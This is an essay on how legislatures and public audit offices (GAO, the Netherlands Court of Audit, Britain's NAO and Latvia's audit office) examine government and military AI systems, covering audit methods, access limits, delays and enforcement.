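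Some countries have inspectors who deal only with intelligence or surveillance. The Dutch review committee for the intelligence and security services (CTIVD) can search the services' computer systems directly, without asking for a particular file. In 2022 it reported on tools that automatically search and combine information from open sources, and concluded that the law lacked sufficient safeguards for them. The committee could judge what the tools actually did, even though software bought to search public information might have seemed too ordinary to mention to a legislature.

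Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the use of surveillance powers. The law lets the commissioner require access to technical systems and provides for a panel of technology experts. But the commissioner's office learned of a serious failure at MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, only when MI5 reported it in 2019. One of the agency's computer environments had poor controls on how long staff kept surveillance data and who could copy it. People inside MI5 had known about the risk well before the agency reported it. A tribunal later ruled that MI5 had broken the law.

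Neither case involved measuring an AI model's errors, and both bodies mainly deal with surveillance, so the cases are an imperfect guide to inspecting a targeting system. The British case shows that inspectors with strong powers can still miss a problem if nobody tells them where to look. The Dutch form of access reduces that risk and would be fairly easy to copy. A US inspector general could have a permanent account on a system such as Maven, which would let staff draw their own 500 cases without telling the program office which ones.

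## What public auditors have found

A public auditor works for the legislature rather than the department it examines. The president can dismiss an inspector general but not the comptroller general, who heads GAO for a single 15-year term. GAO can also compare agencies. But its staff work outside the departments, so they depend on officials to hand over records and are less likely than an inspector general's staff to hear that something has gone wrong.

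Members of the minority party can use GAO too. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate homeland security committee, and Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, requested its April 2026 study of AI purchases. Raskin and Garcia could have asked GAO for a study of military AI, but they would have had a long wait, since the study for Peters and Tillis took 18 months.

Audit offices in several countries have reviewed their governments' AI. Most used surveys, documents and interviews to learn how agencies manage it. The Dutch auditors came closest to examining the systems themselves, but even their main findings were about safeguards rather than measured error rates.

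### How an algorithm audit works

GAO published an accountability framework for AI in 2021 and presented it again in 2025 testimony about the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its four principles are governance, data, performance and monitoring. An auditor can check each one by reviewing documents or by testing. The table compares the two methods for an imaginary model that flags benefit claims for fraud.

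| Principle | What the auditor asks | Evidence on paper | Evidence from a test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Who answers for the model's mistakes? | A risk plan that names an official | The official shows how to switch the model off |
| Data | Did the model learn from people like today's claimants? | The agency's description of the data | The auditor compares the training data with recent claims |
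| Performance | How often is it wrong, and about whom? | The agency's own test report | The auditor runs the model on claims with known outcomes |
| Monitoring | Would anyone notice if it got worse? | A monitoring plan | The auditor feeds in faulty data and waits for an alarm |

An agency's documentation can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose an agency reports that its model is right 97% of the time and that 3% of claims are fraudulent. A model that never flagged anyone would also be right 97% of the time. An auditor who only confirmed that the agency had tested such a model would pass it, but running it on 100 known frauds would show that it caught none.

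The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a more technical guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, first published in 2020. It warns that developers may concentrate on improving one numerical score and neglect fairness or legal requirements. Auditors can start with the documentation, then rerun the model or rebuild parts of it to see whether they get the same results. For that they need the data, enough computing power and staff who can read code, which many audit offices lack.

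The Netherlands Court of Audit also built its own framework for auditing algorithms, which it introduced in *Understanding Algorithms* (2021). The framework includes ethics, which the court found the government had largely neglected. The court argued that citizens should be able to understand how an algorithm is used and know where to ask questions or object. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, published in the journal of INTOSAI, the international association of public auditors, explains that the court also tested the framework to see whether it was useful. Auditors need an agreed standard like this because otherwise an agency can reply that it was never told what standard its algorithms had to meet.

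An agency can adopt a framework without changing how it builds AI systems. GAO recommended that the Pentagon align its AI strategy with good practice. The Pentagon included the four principles in its 2023 strategy and in guidance to its components, and GAO counted the recommendation as met. That decision was fair because the recommendation was about strategy, but it didn't establish whether project teams would follow the principles.

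### GAO's review of ten Pentagon projects

GAO's report of October 14, 2026 gives a partial answer. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested it in a 2024 report on that year's defense bill. GAO used the Pentagon's own "Responsible AI" standard, which consists of six tenets from a 2021 memo and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks for carrying them out.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the military services, Cyber Command and two intelligence agencies. An official from each answered questions about one AI project, and the projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

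Four officials said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). This may be the most troubling answer, because requirements list what a system must do before the military accepts it, and suppliers build to that list. If it omits monitoring or reliability, a supplier has little reason to spend money on them.

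The four projects had not broken any rule, though. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo rather than a formal department instruction, and that some of the projects were at an early stage. All ten components had taken at least one step on governance, and nine had created or begun creating oversight bodies.

GAO's sample of ten is too small to describe the whole department. Officials told GAO that the department probably had more AI projects than the 378 they had counted, EconoTimes reports. GAO did not pick the ten at random, but even if it had, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true department-wide share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

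The findings about the central office are firmer because they do not depend on the sample. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that they had problems during that gap that the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet, and 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

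Two survey responses show why auditors would find it hard to go beyond a survey. The Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where some of the most dangerous uses are. The Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models. It therefore could not fully explain to an auditor how such a model works.

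GAO relied on what officials said about the ten systems and did not test any of them. A bad system described confidently would therefore have looked better in the results than a good one described candidly. The six officials who reported risks may well have been the more careful ones, since nearly every system used in combat has risks.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage in the office that runs the program, which had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. NPR reported that it had done neither by October 22, but only eight days had passed. The Pentagon seems less likely to carry out the staffing recommendation, because officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office was being reorganized.

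The Pentagon rules that GAO audits against are also changing. GAO notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy defined Responsible AI partly as using models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military uses. The Pentagon would therefore be following that part of its policy if it bought models without such limits. GAO can check whether a department follows its own rules, but it can't impose stricter ones, as Congress can.

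### GAO's study of 13 purchases

For its April 2026 report on how agencies buy AI, GAO examined 13 purchases in depth: four each at the Defense Department and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration. Its staff read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to early 2025, along with supporting documents, and interviewed the officials involved.

The auditors found the civilian cases mainly through public inventories and news reports. One agency's leaders suggested a system that its public inventory did not list. For the military cases, officials let the auditors review a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Hardly anyone outside the executive branch sees such a list, so the auditors could learn more than most members of Congress can find out for themselves.

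GAO's main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI, such as which contract terms secured the government's rights to data or required proper testing. The White House budget office wants agencies to share such lessons through a common website, but agency officials told GAO they weren't ready to contribute because their own policies didn't require them to collect any. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed.

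Sharing these lessons could save agencies a lot of money and trouble. For example, an agency that forgot to ask for access to a model's test results might warn the next one. Members of Congress had also raised concerns that vendors train models on flawed data and that models get worse over time. GAO could not determine whether either had happened to any of the 13 systems, because that would have required testing them. It studied the contracts, the problems officials described, and how ready the agencies were to share what they knew.

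That was a reasonable choice for a study of purchasing, but it means a senator could read GAO's two main AI reports of 2026, which together cover 23 cases, without learning how often any of the systems made a mistake.

### The Dutch audits

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit selected nine algorithms through a risk analysis and examined each against its framework. Some were simple, such as one that matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations. Others made partly automated decisions, for instance on housing benefits or whether someone was medically fit to drive.

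Three of the nine met all the basic requirements, and six did not. The failures were quite specific:

- The police had a system that predicts where and when crime is likely, and it had no check for bias.
- The office responsible for identity documents could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photos correctly. An outside company had developed the software.
- Six of the nine organizations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

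The last of these isn't specific to AI, but an agency that doesn't know who can change the data can't be sure why the results changed, however good the model is. One of the organizations with weak controls was the benefits department of the tax authority, which had run the model in the childcare benefits scandal.

These findings are much more useful to a legislator than a count of policies, because each concerns a named system and an agency that can fix it. They still don't include the police system's error rate. The auditors showed that the system lacked a check for bias, but not whether it was biased. Showing that a check is missing takes less time than testing for bias, and it makes the agency responsible for doing the test.

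The state secretary for digitization responded by promising to work with the agencies on the problems and to tell parliament about further steps before the summer. But the Netherlands Court of Audit called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because it seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). A minister can therefore accept an audit while the agency that runs the algorithm resists it.

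The court also warned against simply switching off an algorithm that fails. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The court used a different method for its latest government-wide count, from October 2024. It asked 70 organizations to list their AI systems and interviewed 11 of them (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024). No one tested the systems. The organizations listed 433, of which 167 were experiments and 141 had already ended, so at most 125 were in regular use. The police had the most systems, with 23.

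In a survey for the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), organizations said that they had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of their AI systems. They did not know whether 35% of the systems in use were meeting expectations, sometimes because nobody had set a goal in advance. Yet they reported that 82 of the 141 discontinued systems had worked as well as expected or better. Some good systems end for lack of money or staff, but people also tend to remember their own projects favorably, and an auditor who relies on a survey can't correct for that.

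The organizations rated only 30 systems as high risk. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) pointed out that the organizations had a reason to avoid the label, because high-risk systems must meet strict requirements under the EU's AI Act. The court's vice-president called for some form of independent check so that parliament could trust the ratings. An audit office could do this with little work by reassessing a random sample of 40 systems rated low risk.

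The court has continued to examine algorithms. For its review of the government's work in 2025, it chose those at the customs service and the police, according to a letter from the Algemene Rekenkamer. A parliamentary committee sent it written questions about the resulting reports, and the court answered them on June 9, 2026 (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026). The first question was about outdated computer systems, not algorithms. The committee wanted to know what standard the auditors use to decide whether a ministry is doing enough to prevent failures. Members can ask questions like this without technical training, and the answers help them judge later audits.

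### Britain and Latvia

Britain has the most regular process for following up audits. The National Audit Office reports to Parliament, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which an opposition member chairs by convention, then questions the senior civil servants responsible. The committee publishes its own recommendations, and the government normally replies to each one in writing within about two months.

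The auditors' work on AI began with a late-2023 survey of government bodies. About 70% of those surveyed saw a lack of skills as a barrier. The auditors looked at strategy, responsibilities and plans across the government, but did not test any AI systems.

The committee took up the subject a year later and published its report in March 2025. It complained about slow progress on transparency and about old computer systems, which made up an estimated 28% of central government's systems. AI needs good data, and old systems often store data in forms that newer software can't easily use. The committee also noted that about half of the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled.

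The British auditors' survey led to public questioning and demands that the government had to answer. The Pentagon's one-line email agreeing with GAO looks minimal by comparison. But the British process was slow. The survey was well over a year old when the committee reported, and the most popular chatbots had improved a great deal by then. A committee also can't ask about mistakes the auditors never looked for.

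The State Audit Office of Latvia's *Introduction and Use of Artificial Intelligence in Latvia* (2025) is the clearest example of a review that only collects facts. By design, it has no conclusions or recommendations, and the auditors tested no systems. It is based on public documents, talks with the ministry in charge of AI, and a survey of 119 state institutions, 83 of which replied.

About 17% of the institutions that replied were actively using AI, and 22% planned to. Sixty-nine percent had no guidelines for using it, and 40% had no process for managing its risks. None reported an incident, but institutions with no process for managing risks may also have no way of noticing one.

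The most important finding for a parliament is that Latvian institutions don't account for AI separately, so nobody can tell how much they spend on it. A parliament that wanted to direct or limit AI through the budget would not know which line to change. There was also no overall record of which projects had worked.

The review made no recommendations, so Latvia's parliament and ministries had nothing to accept or reject. It was still a useful starting point. The auditors prepared their questions with colleagues from ten other countries, including France, Poland and Israel, so that they could compare results. Sharing this kind of work can greatly help a small audit office that can't afford its own machine-learning team, and the same countries could share test methods next.

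### Should courts defer to audited AI?

Audits could also affect court challenges to agency decisions. Judges have often deferred to agencies on technical questions they found hard to follow. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said as the Supreme Court discussed *Chevron* (1984), a case about complicated air pollution rules, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The ruling required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court ended that rule in 2024.

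Caputo proposes "deference to audit" as part of a replacement. A judge would check whether the agency had audited the AI system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than try to understand the system or simply trust the agency's expertise. If the agency had done so, the judge would give its use of the system more weight.

The idea would suit judges, who are better at checking whether someone followed a standard than at evaluating a model. It would also give agencies a strong reason to test their systems, since testing would help them win cases. And because one audit can cover a system that makes thousands of decisions, the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. Caputo contrasts this with how the government now makes rules, citing a recent change to one number in an air-quality standard that took three years, drew 700,000 comments and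 needed a 200-page explanation.

A judge who relies on an audit looks less closely at the case, so the person who brought it loses some protection. This is fair only if the auditors would have found the fault that the judge no longer looks for. To find it, they would need access to the system, the skill to test it, and no stake in the result. Without such auditors, the judge would be relying on the agency's own paperwork.

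An overall accuracy figure would not be enough either. Suppose a benefits system decides 100,000 claims a year, one per person. It gets 1% wrong for the 90,000 people with steady incomes and 20% for the 10,000 whose incomes vary. That is 900 mistakes in the larger group and 2,000 in the smaller, or 2.9% overall. A court that accepted the 2.9% error rate would be deferring to a system that wrongly decides the claims of one in five of the people most likely to appear before it.

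An audit can also miss a legal error. Australia's Robodebt software correctly applied an unlawful rule, so a test of whether it followed the rule would have shown no error. A court should therefore defer to an audit on how well a system performs its task, but decide for itself whether the task is legal.

Under Caputo's plan, agencies arrange audits of their own uses of AI. They know their systems best, but they would also choose the tests, and the Dutch ratings suggest the risk of letting an organization grade itself when it gains from a good grade. Audits by independent public auditors would be more convincing, but there are far too few of these auditors. If GAO had four teams, and each could properly test one system every three months, they would need about 28 years to test the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 civilian inventory.

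GAO is also still building its own knowledge of AI. In its August 2026 strategy, it rates itself "foundational" or "developing", the lower levels on its scale, in all five areas covered (GAO, 2026). The ratings are for GAO's own use of AI, so they are only indirect evidence of its ability to audit others' use of it. But an office at an early stage with its own tools probably has few experts to spare.

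Supporters could reply that waiting makes no sense, because courts can't evaluate AI well today and people have little protection. A rule that rewarded audits would create demand for auditors, much as legal requirements for company accounts helped create a large accounting profession. This is a good reply, but it doesn't justify giving every audit the same weight from the start. A court could treat an agency's own audit as one piece of evidence, and defer only when independent auditors had tested the version of the system that made the decision and reported separate results for the groups it might treat badly.

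Most military and intelligence AI would be unaffected, because the people it harms rarely get a case heard in court. For those systems, the legislature rather than the courts has to decide how much an audit proves.

### Timing, access and enforcement

Most audits begin after an agency has started using a system and end long after that. GAO's survey of the ten Pentagon projects closed on August 14, 2025, and the report came out 14 months later, though GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026. In the meantime, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil and doubled the number of Maven users.

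Delay matters less for findings about management. For example, a council that had no charter in 2025 still had none in 2026. Error rates go out of date much faster. If a vendor replaces its model every four months and an audit takes a year, the published error rate will describe a model three versions old.

Auditors could reduce the problem by keeping a few hundred cases with known answers and running each new version of the model on them before the agency switches to it. This would take days instead of a year. The cases would have to stay secret so that a vendor couldn't train the model to pass, and the auditors would need to replace some of them regularly as the work changed. A legislature could also ask for an audit earlier. Some of the ten projects that GAO reviewed were still in development, when findings are easier to act on.

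Access is a bigger obstacle for secret systems. US law gives GAO a right to agency records "within a reasonable time", and this works for ordinary information. Congress ordered the DoD Inspector General to find out how well GAO's requests to the Pentagon are handled. The resulting *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) reports that GAO carried out 741 reviews involving the Pentagon from October 2021 to August 2024 and named only five in which it had met significant delays.

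The inspector general examined three of the five GAO reviews: one on nuclear weapons, one on the laws of war and one on new Army and Marine Corps units. The Pentagon took between 10 and 23 months to give GAO the sensitive documents it needed for each. These were among the worst cases, so they don't show how long access to secret material typically takes. But an audit of how AI chooses targets would need the same kinds of documents, such as operation plans and orders.

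GAO's stronger tool is a formal written demand from the comptroller general to the head of the department, who then has 20 days to respond. If that fails, GAO can report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue, although the president can block a lawsuit over records on foreign intelligence. In all three cases, GAO kept negotiating instead of sending a formal demand, perhaps because it has to work with the same officials on hundreds of other reviews. A committee could help by asking GAO to send the demand after a fixed period, say 90 days, so that it would seem routine rather than hostile.

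The Pentagon also reviews GAO's drafts for secrets before publication, which causes more delay. Between May and November 2023, it returned almost 70% of those reviews after the deadline, according to a GAO letter.

Auditors can only recommend changes, even when their work is prompt and thorough. Federal agencies carry out roughly three quarters of GAO's recommendations within four years, which is a respectable record, but four years is a long time for AI. The Pentagon has also been slow, carrying out only 19 of the 89 recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities in about a year from June 2023.

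In 2023 GAO recommended that the Pentagon identify its AI workforce so that it could tell whether it had enough people. The Pentagon partly agreed and gave GAO a plan in August 2024. According to a GAO status update, a year later the Pentagon had provided nothing further and expected to finish some of the work only in March 2027. In the October 2026 report, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on this and other earlier recommendations.

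Congress can do that in one sentence of the yearly defense bill. It can also hold back money until a department complies. In the fiscal 2026 defense act, it withheld part of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over footage of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Members could similarly withhold the last part of an AI program's funding until GAO confirms that the department has fixed a particular fault.
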